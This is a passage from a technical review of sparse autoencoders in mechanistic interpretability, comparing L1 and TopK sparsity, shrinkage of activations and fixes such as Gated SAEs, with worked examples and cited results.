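# TopK and L1 sparsity in sparse autoencoders: how they work, where they fail, and what hierarchical training fixes

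## What a sparse autoencoder is and how its sparsity is measured

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It represents each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers hope that each direction matches something a person can name, such as Arabic script or a DNA sequence, so that they can use the list to describe what the larger network computes. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain trained networks by breaking them into understandable parts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023), from Anthropic, applied an SAE to a one-layer language model. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024), from OpenAI, applied the method to GPT-4.

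### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model handles text in pieces called tokens. At each layer it computes a list of d numbers for every token, called activations, which can be treated as a point in d-dimensional space. In some layers each number is the output of one neuron, but trying to understand the network one neuron at a time mostly fails. For example, one neuron in the model that Bricken and colleagues studied responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call a neuron that responds to unrelated inputs like these polysemantic.

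The usual explanation is superposition. Suppose the network represents each feature (a property of its input) as a direction in activation space. A space of d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d. A network that tolerates a little overlap can therefore store many more features than it has neurons. Most features are then spread over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many features.

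Features whose directions overlap interfere with each other. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with five features in a plane, their directions 72 degrees apart like the corners of a pentagon. If features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, a measurement along direction 1 gives 1.31 instead of 1, because feature 2 adds 0.31. The network can tolerate this interference as long as few features are present at once.

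Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to see when such an arrangement appears. In one experiment, a network had to represent five features of unequal importance in only two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it stored all five, as a pentagon. They thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks, and the evidence there is still partly indirect. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) observes that a language model has to represent more than fifty thousand tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions, so some overlap looks unavoidable. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) calls superposition "a leading account", which seems about right.

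But superposition does not fully explain polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained models so sparse that superposition disappeared, and the neurons stayed polysemantic. They explain this with a small calculation. Suppose a model has a single on/off neuron and four mutually exclusive, equally common features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the model's average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favors the polysemantic neuron. This is one reason the group stopped trying to build networks with monosemantic neurons and turned to decomposing ordinary networks after training.

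### From activations to latents and back

An SAE takes an activation x, a list of d numbers, and computes two things from it:

z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a fixed baseline b_pre from the activation, multiplies the result by a matrix W_enc with n rows and d columns, and adds b_enc, which holds one offset for each row. ReLU then sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The output z is a list of n numbers, one for each hidden unit, or latent, of the SAE. A latent is active, or fires, when its number is above zero.

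The second line is the decoder. Its matrix W_dec has d rows and n columns, and each column is one latent's direction. Multiplying by z adds up those directions, each scaled by its latent's activation. Adding the baseline back gives the reconstruction x̂, which should be close to x. The decoder directions together form the dictionary, and n is its width. Usually n is much larger than d. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with from 512 to 131,072 latents.

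Suppose an SAE for the pentagon has five latents, and each latent's encoder and decoder directions both equal a different one of the five feature directions. The baseline is zero, and every offset is −0.31 to cancel the interference. Feature 1 points along (1, 0) and feature 2 along (0.309, 0.951), so an input with both features at strength 1 is x = (1.309, 0.951).

| Latent | W_enc x | After the offset | Activation z |
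|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.309 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 1.309 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 3 | −0.500 | −0.810 | 0 |
| 4 | −1.618 | −1.928 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.500 | −0.810 | 0 |

Only the two correct latents fire. The decoder returns 0.999 times direction 1 plus 0.999 times direction 2, which is (1.308, 0.950), almost exactly the input.

When only feature 1 is present, x = (1, 0). Latent 1 has a value of 1 before the offset and 0.69 after it. Latents 2 and 5, whose directions are the neighbours of direction 1, have values of 0.309 each, and the offset is just large enough to bring them to zero. The SAE again picks out the right feature, but its reconstruction is (0.69, 0), which is too short by almost a third. Without the offset, latents 2 and 5 would have fired for features that are absent. So even with a perfect dictionary, choosing which latents fire can conflict with getting their sizes right.

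The SAE learns its directions during training. They start out arbitrary, and gradient descent adjusts them along with all the other weights, repeatedly changing each weight slightly to lower a loss.

### Counting latents and scoring the reconstruction

The standard measure of sparsity is L0, the number of active latents. It is 2 for the first input above and 1 for the second. Papers normally report its average over many inputs. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, compares SAEs for the language model Qwen3-1.7B at average L0 values of 80 and 160.

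Reconstruction error is the squared distance between x and x̂. For the second input it is 0.31², or 0.096. On its own that number says little, because a network with larger activations produces larger errors. So researchers divide it by the error of a trivial guesser that always answers with the average activation x̄. The result is the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

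Explained variance is 1 − FVU. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE that does no better than always predicting the average activation. If the five pentagon features each fire alone and equally often, the average activation is the centre of the pentagon and every input lies at distance 1 from it. The FVU is then 0.096 and the explained variance is 90.4%.

Explained variance can be misleading for SAEs trained on real language models. Some models produce massive activations, which are unusually large values in a few dimensions, and these can put nearly all the variance along one direction. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well gets a high score almost regardless of how well it reconstructs the rest. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance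 outside the dominant direction unexplained. If the dominant direction holds a share w of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, the FVU for everything else is about 1/(1 − w) times the reported FVU. For this model, that factor is roughly 890.

Another test measures how much worse the language model predicts the next token when researchers replace an activation with its reconstruction during a run. Here too, how good the result looks depends heavily on the scale. Gao and colleagues tested an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and it scored 98.2% on a scale where zero means deleting the activation altogether. Yet with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing budget.

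### Why nobody simply minimises L0

The natural training goal would be low error plus low L0, but L0 is a count, which makes it hard to minimize by gradient descent. Shrinking an activation from 0.8 to 0.7 leaves the count unchanged. The count drops by one only when the activation reaches zero, and it is flat everywhere else, so gradient descent has no slope to follow.

Searching for the best latents is also impractical. Even with a finished dictionary, finding the best reconstruction from k latents means choosing the best subset of size k. The pentagon has only ten pairs to try, but a dictionary of 32,768 latents, a size Gao and colleagues used in their comparisons, has more than 10^109 subsets of size 32. Lu (2026) explains in *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case in a reasonable time, and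 few expect one. In *NP-hardness of ℓ0 minimization problems*, Nguyen, Soussen and colleagues extended the analysis to coefficients that cannot be negative, as in an SAE.

An SAE's encoder makes one quick estimate per input instead of attempting the search. Bricken and colleagues tried several more sophisticated algorithms, but they worried that a powerful enough search could find features that the language model itself has no way to read, since the model doesn't solve NP-hard problems between layers.

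Two methods of making the guess sparse have dominated. The first, the L1 penalty, adds the sum of the activations to the loss. Unlike the count of nonzero activations, this sum falls smoothly as an activation shrinks, so it has a gradient that training can follow all the way down to zero. With a fixed dictionary, the penalty also makes the problem convex, so any local optimum is the best solution overall. SAEs still benefit from the gradient, but they lose that guarantee because they learn the dictionary at the same time.

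TopK drops the L1 penalty and instead keeps the k largest latents on each input, setting the rest to zero. The number of active latents therefore never exceeds k, and training only minimizes reconstruction error. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) later introduced a third method, which gives each latent a threshold and estimates how changing that threshold would affect the average L0.

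### Why a good score is only a stand-in

For a given training method and dictionary size, fewer active latents generally mean a larger reconstruction error. Researchers therefore plot error against L0 and prefer the method whose curve is lower. This trade-off has guided most SAE design, but neither error nor L0 measures whether an SAE has found the network's features, which was the original goal.

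Gao and colleagues give the clearest counterexample, an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 that reconstructs every input perfectly but reveals nothing about the features. A finite version in the pentagon's plane has 360 latents spaced one degree apart around the circle, and only the best match fires. Every input's direction is within half a degree of a latent's, so the loss is under 0.01% of the input's squared length. The input made of features 1 and 2 activates only the latent at 36 degrees. L0 falls from 2 to 1 with very little error, but that latent represents a mixture of the two features instead of either one. The 360 directions would be the same however many features the plane contained.

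Experiments with synthetic data suggest that this problem also affects finite dictionaries. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them found only 7–9% of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, found 43%.

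Choosing an SAE by the plot can even mean rejecting a correct one in favor of an incorrect one. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) compares a trained SAE with one built by hand from the correct features of a toy model. When both are limited to fewer latents than the number of features present, the trained SAE has lower error because it mixes features together.

Researchers still use the trade-off curve mostly because nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check against. Bricken and colleagues spent some time looking for a single measure of whether an SAE was working and found nothing satisfactory. In *SAEBench*, a suite of eight tests for SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) call the curve "necessary but not sufficient". In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a review of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) likewise treat the recovery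 of true structure as a goal separate from the training objective.

### Features that come together

Unlike the features in the pentagon example, real features are rarely independent. Two features are correlated when they occur together more or less often than chance would produce. They are hierarchical when one, the child, can occur only if the other, the parent, does. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives the example of a golden retriever, which is a dog, which is an animal. Its artificial data enforces this rule by setting a child's strength to zero whenever its parent is absent. It can also make siblings mutually exclusive, since no animal is both a dog and a bird.

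When features are hierarchical, a sparse autoencoder can use fewer active latents through feature absorption. Suppose that one latent stands for "animal" and another for "dog". Each dog then requires two active latents. If the dog latent instead writes both directions, one is enough and the reconstruction is just as good. The animal latent can then stay inactive on dogs, and someone who reads it as "animal" will be wrong about every dog in the data. The same argument applies whether a penalty or a fixed k limits the number of active latents.

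Some faults of SAEs might therefore come from L1 or TopK in particular, and others from sparsity itself. Since late 2024 researchers have tried to fix them with hierarchical training, a name for two different methods. One trains nested sets of latents, from the first few in the dictionary up to the full width, so that each set can reconstruct the input on its own. The other keeps the whole dictionary available throughout and trains it at several values of k. Which faults does each method remove, which does it leave in place, and does it introduce new ones?

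## The L1 penalty, up to 2023

Researchers used L1 penalties long before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. Two papers from 1996, one on vision and one on statistics, contain most of the ideas that SAE researchers later borrowed.

In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field asked why cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals respond to edges at a particular place, angle and scale. They described each small patch of a photograph as a weighted sum of learned images, which correspond to an SAE's decoder directions. Training minimized the reconstruction error plus λ times a penalty for spreading weight over many learned images, where λ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. They tried three penalties, including the sum of absolute values, which is the L1 penalty. All three gave similar results, and the published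 result for photographs used a different one, log(1 + x²).

All three costs favor concentrated activity. For example, the activations (1, 0) and (0.707, 0.707) have the same length, but their absolute values sum to 1 and 1.41. Training on patches from ten photographs of the American northwest produced 192 images, most of them short, oriented edges much like the ones the cells respond to. The method also recovered the components of artificial images that Olshausen and Field had built. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) then examined codes with more elements than the input has dimensions, which an SAE needs to undo superposition.

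Someone who predicts an outcome from many measurements often wants a formula that uses only a few of them. Picking the best subset gives such a formula, but a small change in the data can change which measurements it includes. Ridge regression, which penalizes the squares of the coefficients, is more stable but sets none of them to zero. In *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, Tibshirani (1996) proposed limiting the sum of the coefficients' absolute values instead. This method, called the lasso, sets some coefficients to exactly zero and keeps much of ridge regression's stability.

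### The loss that SAEs used in 2023

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and Bricken and colleagues published their SAEs within weeks of each other. Both groups trained on essentially the same loss, averaged over many inputs:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The sum in the L1 penalty needs no absolute value signs, because ReLU makes every activation zero or positive. Olshausen and Field searched step by step for the best activations for each image. An encoder instead estimates the activations in one step, which takes little enough computation for the 8 billion inputs that Bricken and colleagues used.

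Cunningham and colleagues used the same directions for encoding and decoding, partly to save memory and partly so that each latent would have only one direction to interpret. Bricken and colleagues let the encoder and decoder directions differ. They found that when latents had similar decoder directions, their encoder directions were further apart, which helped distinguish similar features.

Cunningham and colleagues tested whether the latents were interpretable by having GPT-4 describe each one from examples and GPT-3.5 predict its activations from the description. In the early layers of Pythia-70M, a small open language model, the predictions were far better for SAE latents than for directions from older methods. This advantage shrank with depth and nearly vanished in the last layer. The reconstructions also lost enough information that substituting them for one layer's activations raised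 the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 25 to 40.

The penalty seems to be responsible for much of what these SAEs find. *Research Report*, a post about SAEs trained on a model that plays the board game Othello, counted latents that accurately signalled the state of one square. It found 29 with an L1 penalty, out of 180 possible combinations of square and state, and one without any sparsity penalty.

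### What the penalty does to one latent

Take a single latent whose decoder direction has length 1, and ignore all the others. Let a be the size of the input along that direction, so that an activation of z = a would reconstruct this part of the input perfectly. Training then has to minimize

(a − z)² + λz, with z at or above 0.

The slope of this expression is −2(a − z) + λ, which is zero when z = a − λ/2. If a is smaller than λ/2, that value is negative and ReLU cannot produce it. The loss then rises all the way from z = 0 upward, so the best choice is zero. Both cases fit in one formula, which statisticians call soft thresholding:

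z = max(0, a − λ/2)

With λ = 0.4, the L1 penalty lowers the latent by 0.2, or sets it to zero if the input is below 0.2. An input of a = 1.0 gives z = 0.8, and an input of a = 0.15 gives z = 0. A ReLU encoder can compute this exactly with an offset of −0.2.

So the same subtraction produces both the zeros and the shrinkage. In the pentagon example, the offset cancelled interference from neighbouring features. Here the activation is too small even though there are no neighbours. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) illustrates this with λ = 1, where an SAE with one latent reconstructs an input of 1 as ½.

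The two obvious alternatives to the L1 penalty are a squared penalty and an L0 penalty. The squared penalty, λz², gives z = a/(1 + λ), which is zero only when a is. Its slope shrinks to zero along with z, so it never pushes a positive activation all the way to zero, while the slope of the L1 penalty stays at λ however small z becomes. A true L0 penalty adds a fixed amount for every active latent, and leaves z = a whenever activating the latent reduces the reconstruction error by more than that amount. An L0 penalty of 0.04 per latent switches latents off when a is below 0.2, the same threshold as the L1 penalty in this example.

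| Input a | L1 penalty, 0.4z | Squared penalty, 0.4z² | Charge of 0.04 if active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 0.11 | 0 |

In this example, the L1 penalty sets the same latent to zero as the L0 penalty does, but it underestimates the other two, by 20% for the strong input and 40% for the moderate one.

Tibshirani derived the same formulas for uncorrelated predictors and noted that the best subset of size k then consists of the k largest coefficients. TopK uses the same rule. The paper's prostate cancer example shows the difference on real data. The lasso and best-subset selection kept the same three of eight predictors, but the lasso gave smaller coefficients for cancer size (0.56, compared with 0.65 for the best subset) and prostate weight (0.10, compared with 0.25).

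The formula is exact for an SAE only when the active latents' directions are perpendicular, because otherwise changing one activation changes the best value of the others.

### Why the decoder's length has to be controlled

The derivation assumed a decoder direction of length 1. Without that condition, training could lower the penalty without making anything sparser.

The decoder adds z times its direction to the reconstruction. If training makes the direction 100 times longer and z 100 times smaller, the product stays the same. In the example with a = 1.0, an activation of 0.01 now reconstructs the input perfectly at a penalty of 0.004. This has the same effect as dividing λ by 100, so the weak input of 0.15, which ought to be switched off, would be reconstructed as 0.148.

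Cunningham et al. and Bricken et al. closed this loophole by holding every decoder direction to length 1. (Olshausen and Field had also controlled the lengths of their learned images, by adjusting them until all the activations had equal variance.) Resetting the lengths after every training step discards part of the update without the optimizer accounting for it. Bricken et al. got slightly lower loss by removing, before each step, the part of the gradient that would have changed a direction's length.

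Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes from April of that year, describes another solution. It lets the lengths vary but multiplies each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction:

penalty = λ Σ zᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

Here dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i. Making dᵢ longer and zᵢ smaller by the same factor no longer changes the penalty. After training, the team rescales the model so that each direction has length 1 again, without changing the reconstructions. They believed the new penalty was the most important change they had made to their training since 2023. Their new setup left fewer than 1% of latents dead, although they had not tested each change separately.

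### Why L1 seemed a fair substitute for L0

The mathematical case for L1 is good if the dictionary is known. If an input is a sum of a few dictionary directions, and the directions don't overlap too much, then the combination with the smallest sum of activations is also the one with the fewest active latents, and ordinary convex optimization can find it. Cunningham and colleagues cited a textbook for this theory. They also cited an earlier experiment by Sharkey and colleagues in which SAEs recovered known features from artificial data.

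This argument is weaker when the SAE also has to learn the dictionary, because the theorems compare different ways of writing an input with a fixed set of directions. Training can also lower the loss by changing the directions, and the true directions may not give the lowest loss.

The pentagon shows how this can happen. A latent pointing midway between features 1 and 2 can by itself reconstruct the input made of both, with an activation of 1.618. The correct dictionary needs two activations of 1, which sum to 2, so the midway latent lowers the L1 penalty by about a fifth. If the two features usually occur together, training can favor the midway latent over the true features. A theorem about the correct dictionary cannot rule this out, because the midway direction isn't in that dictionary.

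The mixture also lowers L0, so training would still favor it if an SAE could minimize L0 directly. This particular failure therefore doesn't come from using L1 as a substitute for L0.

It is less clear whether any theorem covers the case that SAEs face. *Research Report* found no proof for a learned dictionary with more directions than dimensions in the sources that the 2023 papers cite, but it also says that its author knew very little about the field. Some theorems do cover learned dictionaries, but one that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite, by Wang, Wu and Yu (2020), is about complete dictionaries, which have only as many directions as dimensions. Even a theorem about the lowest possible loss would not show that gradient descent reaches it, or that a one-pass encoder can compute the right activations.

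Bricken and colleagues already suspected that the penalty might be too strong. Their SAEs learned hundreds of latents for the word "the" in different contexts, such as physics texts. Representing "the" in a physics text with one latent for the word and another for physics would take two active latents instead of one, so L1 may have pushed training toward the specialized latents. But they thought the language model itself probably had some specialized features too. If it stored "the" and physics separately, it could only add their predictions together, while a dedicated feature for the combination allows sharper predictions.

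### Choosing λ

The data alone don't determine the right λ. When Cunningham and colleagues varied it, error rose smoothly as the number of active latents fell, and the curve had no bend to mark a natural stopping point. They took this as some evidence that activations have no single correct sparse decomposition. In practice, researchers train SAEs at several values of λ and choose one by examining L0, the error and the latents.

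The value of λ also means little outside its own setup. Cunningham and colleagues used 0.00086 for their main interpretability tests, while Anthropic's notes recommend 5 as a default. One reason is the scale of the activations. The penalty subtracts λ/2 whether the activations are around 1 or around 100, so the same λ can be severe for one model and negligible for another. Another reason is how the code calculates the error. Bricken and colleagues averaged the squared error over the dimensions instead of summing it, and in a layer of 512 neurons, a λ of 0.00078 with the averaged error is equivalent to 0.4 with the summed error.

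Anthropic's team tried to make λ more portable by rescaling each dataset so that its activations had an average length of √d, where d is the number of dimensions. They also raised λ gradually from zero over the first 5% of training. The same λ still gave very different L0 values in different places. These are the results for SAEs with 131,072 latents, trained on two small models. An MLP is a block of neurons within a layer, and the residual stream carries information between layers.

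| Source of the activations | L0 at λ = 2 | L0 at λ = 5 | L0 at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, one-layer model | 99.6 | 38.7 | 20.1 |
| MLP, four-layer model | 264.0 | 69.9 | 26.5 |
| Residual stream, four-layer model | 81.6 | 33.2 | 8.7 |

Raising λ from 2 to 10 divides L0 by about five in the first row and by about ten in the second, so no simple conversion would work either.

This happens because the penalty acts on the sum of the activations, and different numbers of active latents can produce the same sum. One latent at 1.0 adds the same penalty as ten latents at 0.1. Very weak activations add a lot to L0 and almost nothing to the loss, so training barely constrains their number. Anthropic's team saw cases where training for twice as long with half as many latents changed both the error and the L1 term by less than 1%, but cut L0 by 30%.

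All this makes it hard to compare SAEs. Suppose a new design has lower error than an old one at the same λ, but also a higher L0. The improvement might come from the design or just from the extra active latents. To separate the two, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained each design at many values of λ and traced its whole trade-off curve, which requires training many SAEs for each comparison. Anthropic's team mostly compared the total loss at a fixed λ instead. That works for two SAEs with the same penalty, but not for comparing an L1 SAE with a TopK SAE, whose loss has no L1 term.

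More recent software can adjust λ during training to reach a chosen L0. The controller that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built for SynthSAEBench measures L0 on every batch and keeps a running average. It raises λ by up to 0.03% per batch when the average is above the target, and lowers it by up to the same amount when the average is below. Doubling λ therefore takes at least 2,300 batches, out of about 195,000 in a standard run. When L0 is already moving toward the target, the controller makes its steps 100 times smaller to avoid overshooting. This let them train L1 SAEs at average L0 values from 15 to 45 and compare them with other designs at the same sparsity.

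The controller reaches a target L0 without guesswork, but it still does so by changing λ. If that takes a larger λ, the activations that stay nonzero also shrink more.

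## Shrunken activations and the first repairs, 2024

If the L1 penalty subtracts a fixed amount from every activation, a trained SAE's reconstructions should be shorter than its inputs. Wright and Sharkey (2024) tested this in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* by training an SAE with 2,048 latents on the residual stream after each of Pythia-70M's six layers. The average ratio of reconstruction length to input length was between 0.84 and 0.89 in the first five layers and 0.995 in the last.

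The ratio overstates the problem, though. As Rajamanoharan and colleagues pointed out in their work on Gated SAEs, a reconstruction that leaves something out is shorter than its input even if every activation in it is correct. An SAE that misses 19% of the input's squared length and gets the rest exactly right has a ratio of 0.9 with no shrinkage at all. They therefore measured a different number, γ, chosen so that dividing every reconstruction by γ gives the lowest error:

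γ = (mean of ‖x̂‖²) / (mean of x̂ · x)

Here x̂ · x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. An SAE that merely leaves things out has γ = 1, while one that turns an input of 1.0 into 0.8 has γ = 0.64/0.8 = 0.8. For L1 SAEs on the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma-7B, γ was 0.77 at an average L0 of 10 and 0.88 at an L0 of 28. So the shrinkage is real, and it gets worse as the penalty gets stronger. (Several of their other L1 SAEs had γ above 1, mostly ones in which the great majority of latents had died, so the number means little for an SAE that has trained badly.)

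The soft-threshold formula, which considers one latent at a time, correctly predicts that activations shrink but only roughly predicts by how much. It implies that every latent loses the same amount, no matter how strongly or how often it fires. Wright and Sharkey tested this by retraining the decoder of a finished SAE without the penalty and recording how much each latent's average activation grew. In the layer they examined most closely, growth had almost no correlation with the latent's strength (−0.08), as predicted, but a correlation of 0.57 with the logarithm of its frequency, which the formula doesn't predict. Once they controlled for frequency, growth also correlated with strength (0.38).

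### The refinement test

Gao and colleagues used a more direct test, which they took from older work on sparse coding. It has four steps:

1. Run the trained encoder on an input and record which latents fire.
2. Freeze the decoder, and keep every other latent at zero.
3. Adjust the sizes of the recorded latents, without letting any go negative, until the reconstruction error is as low as possible.
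4. Compare the new sizes with the ones the encoder gave.

An encoder that makes ordinary mistakes will overestimate some activations and underestimate others, so the changes should roughly cancel. If the penalty has pushed all the activations down, most of them should increase.

For example, take three latents with perpendicular directions, inputs of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.15 along them, and λ = 0.4. The L1 SAE gives activations of 0.8, 0.3 and 0, with a squared error of 0.1025. Refinement raises the first two to 1.0 and 0.5. It can't change the third because that latent didn't fire, so an error of 0.0225 remains. Total activation rises by 36% and the error falls by 78%.

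Gao and colleagues found the predicted pattern in real SAEs. Refinement increased activations on average in the L1 models, while the changes in the TopK models were smaller and went both ways. It noticeably reduced the error of both kinds but closed only part of the gap between them, so shrunken activations were not the only reason the L1 SAEs did worse.

The test shows that an encoder underestimates activations, but not why. The pentagon SAE had no penalty, yet it would fail the test on any input with a single feature. Its one active latent would grow by 45%, from 0.69 to 1, to make up for the offset that cancels interference. In a trained L1 SAE, both the penalty and such an offset could contribute to the underestimate.

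### A reproduction in eight dimensions

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the test in a setting with known features. A toy network had to compress 32 features of declining importance into 8 dimensions, with each feature absent 95% of the time. It represented the 22 most important features and dropped the other 10. Bal then trained L1 and TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the network's activations, using three random seeds for each setting.

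Refinement on 5,000 new activations removed 91.2% of the L1 SAE's reconstruction error and increased the size of its active latents by 22.5% on average. For the TopK SAE, refinement removed 64.8% of the error but changed the average size by only −0.05%. Individual TopK activations can therefore be much too large or too small with almost no average bias, because the errors cancel.

Bal also compared the two kinds of SAE directly. In this table, an SAE has recovered a feature if one of its decoder directions, ignoring sign, is within about 26 degrees of the feature's direction. The corresponding latent still may not fire when the feature is present.

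| SAE | Average L0 | Reconstruction error | Share of the 22 features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, λ = 0.1 | 4.42 | 0.0143 | 77% |
| TopK, k = 4 | 4.00 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| L1, λ = 0.01 | 10.69 | 0.0033 | 23% |
| TopK, k = 9 | 8.99 | 0.0006 | 23% |

Near an L0 of 4, TopK had about a quarter less error than L1 with slightly fewer active latents, and it recovered every feature with every seed. Near an L0 of 10, TopK had less than a fifth of L1's error but recovered no more features than L1 did.

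If the refinement percentages apply to the average errors in the table, the refined L1 SAE would have an error of about 0.0013 and the refined TopK SAE about 0.0037. That would mean the L1 SAE already used the better set of latents for reconstruction, and only their sizes were wrong. Gao and colleagues found the opposite on language models, where TopK stayed ahead after refinement.

Neither half of this result is safe to rely on. In 8 dimensions, the difference between 4.0 and 4.4 active latents is not trivial. The SAEs had almost six latents for every feature the network represented, and the features were independent of one another, which real features rarely are. Bal describes the absolute numbers as calibration for the easy case. TopK's lack of bias is the finding most likely to carry over to real models, since Gao and colleagues found it there too.

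### Is rescaling enough?

Small activations are only part of the problem, so rescaling them after training is only a partial fix. Wright and Sharkey trained with the penalty, then froze everything but the decoder's baseline and learned a factor for each latent to restore its size. This reduced the reconstruction error by 6% and recovered 16% of the damage to the language model's perplexity. Retraining the decoder directions as well raised these figures to 9% and 24%. They couldn't retrain the encoder, because without the penalty it soon activated far more latents.

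Most of the damage therefore remained, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues got a similar result on a one-layer model. They froze the directions of an L1 SAE and learned a new scale and offset for each latent's activation. This removed the shrinkage but gave only a small part of the improvement they got from their own design, the Gated SAE. The rest had to come from better encoder or decoder directions.

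To judge the decoders alone, they discarded the encoders and used a search algorithm to choose the latents and their activations for each input. The Gated dictionaries were only slightly better. The best L1 dictionary, from an SAE with an average L0 of about 99, was comparable to the best Gated one, from an SAE with an L0 of about 20. Dictionaries trained at an L0 of about 100 also tended to beat those trained at about 10, even when the search could use only ten latents. This suggests that strong sparsity pressure during training harms the directions, and that L1 SAEs need weaker pressure to learn good ones. It also fits Gao and colleagues' observation that training with a weak L1 penalty and cutting off the small activations afterwards sometimes works better than training with a strong penalty.

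But experiments with known features don't support the idea that L1 always teaches worse directions than TopK. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) generated 768-dimensional activations using between 3,072 and 12,288 known directions, with about 60 active at a time. They scored each SAE on how closely its decoder directions matched the true ones and how well its activations correlated with the true strengths. Then they kept each SAE's dictionary, recomputed the activations for each input by search, and scored those too. A perfect score is 1.

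| True directions | Direction match, L1 | Direction match, TopK | Activations, L1: encoder, then search | Activations, TopK: encoder, then search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.83, then 0.98 | 0.86, then 0.95 |
| 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.78, then 0.96 | 0.61, then 0.67 |
| 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.56, then 0.67 | 0.05, then 0.05 |
| 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.16, then 0.17 | 0.02, then 0.02 |

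With 6,144 directions, the L1 SAE had learned nearly the whole dictionary, while TopK had not. However, the L1 SAEs had more active latents (between 62 and 87 on average, against 60), and the search could change which latents fired as well as their sizes, so not all of the gain in the fourth column comes from undoing shrinkage. This test was still much larger than Bal's and gave the opposite result, so the better method for finding directions seems to depend on the data.

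Choi and colleagues built a method on this result. For every input, it chooses latents by a search with an L1 penalty, refits their sizes without the penalty, and only then updates the dictionary. It recovered the true directions almost perfectly in all 16 of their synthetic settings. The method also drops the encoder and discourages similar latents from firing together, so this success can't be attributed to the refitting alone. But L1 evidently chose latents well enough once its effect on their sizes no longer reached the dictionary.

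Penalizing activation size may also have benefits. Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2, whose activations have one dominant direction. A TopK SAE can reconstruct that direction with one latent pointing along it at an activation of 1, or with two latents pointing 60 degrees to either side, each also at 1, whose sideways parts cancel. If k leaves room for both latents, TopK favors neither solution, and different training runs can learn different ones. An L1 penalty favors the single latent because the pair's total activation is twice as large. With the penalty, separate runs agreed more often on their most important latents, but at the strongest setting 73% of those latents were still only partly aligned with the dominant direction, compared with 94% without the penalty.

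A lower reconstruction error doesn't necessarily mean that a sparse autoencoder has learned a better dictionary. Anthropic's interpretability team noted in June 2024 that fixing shrinkage could lower the error a great deal without changing the dictionary. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that correlated inputs can leave the true dictionary ambiguous even after a method has reduced shrinkage.

### Gated SAEs

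An ordinary encoder uses one number to decide both whether a latent fires and how strongly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues split the two decisions in April 2024, so that the L1 penalty would act on only the first. In their Gated SAE, each latent has a gate value π and a magnitude m:

π = W_gate (x − b_pre) + b_gate

m = ReLU(W_mag (x − b_pre) + b_mag)

zᵢ = mᵢ if πᵢ > 0, and 0 otherwise

To avoid learning a second full encoder matrix, the SAE computes each latent's row in W_mag by multiplying its row in W_gate by a learned positive number. The gate and the magnitude therefore use the same direction in activation space and differ only in scale and offset. This adds just two parameters per latent, and untying the matrices made the results slightly worse.

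Training the gate takes some care, because it is a yes-or-no decision. A small change in π usually leaves the output exactly as it was, so the reconstruction error gives the gate no slope to follow. The loss has two extra terms to deal with this:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ ReLU(πᵢ) + ‖x − x̂_gate‖²

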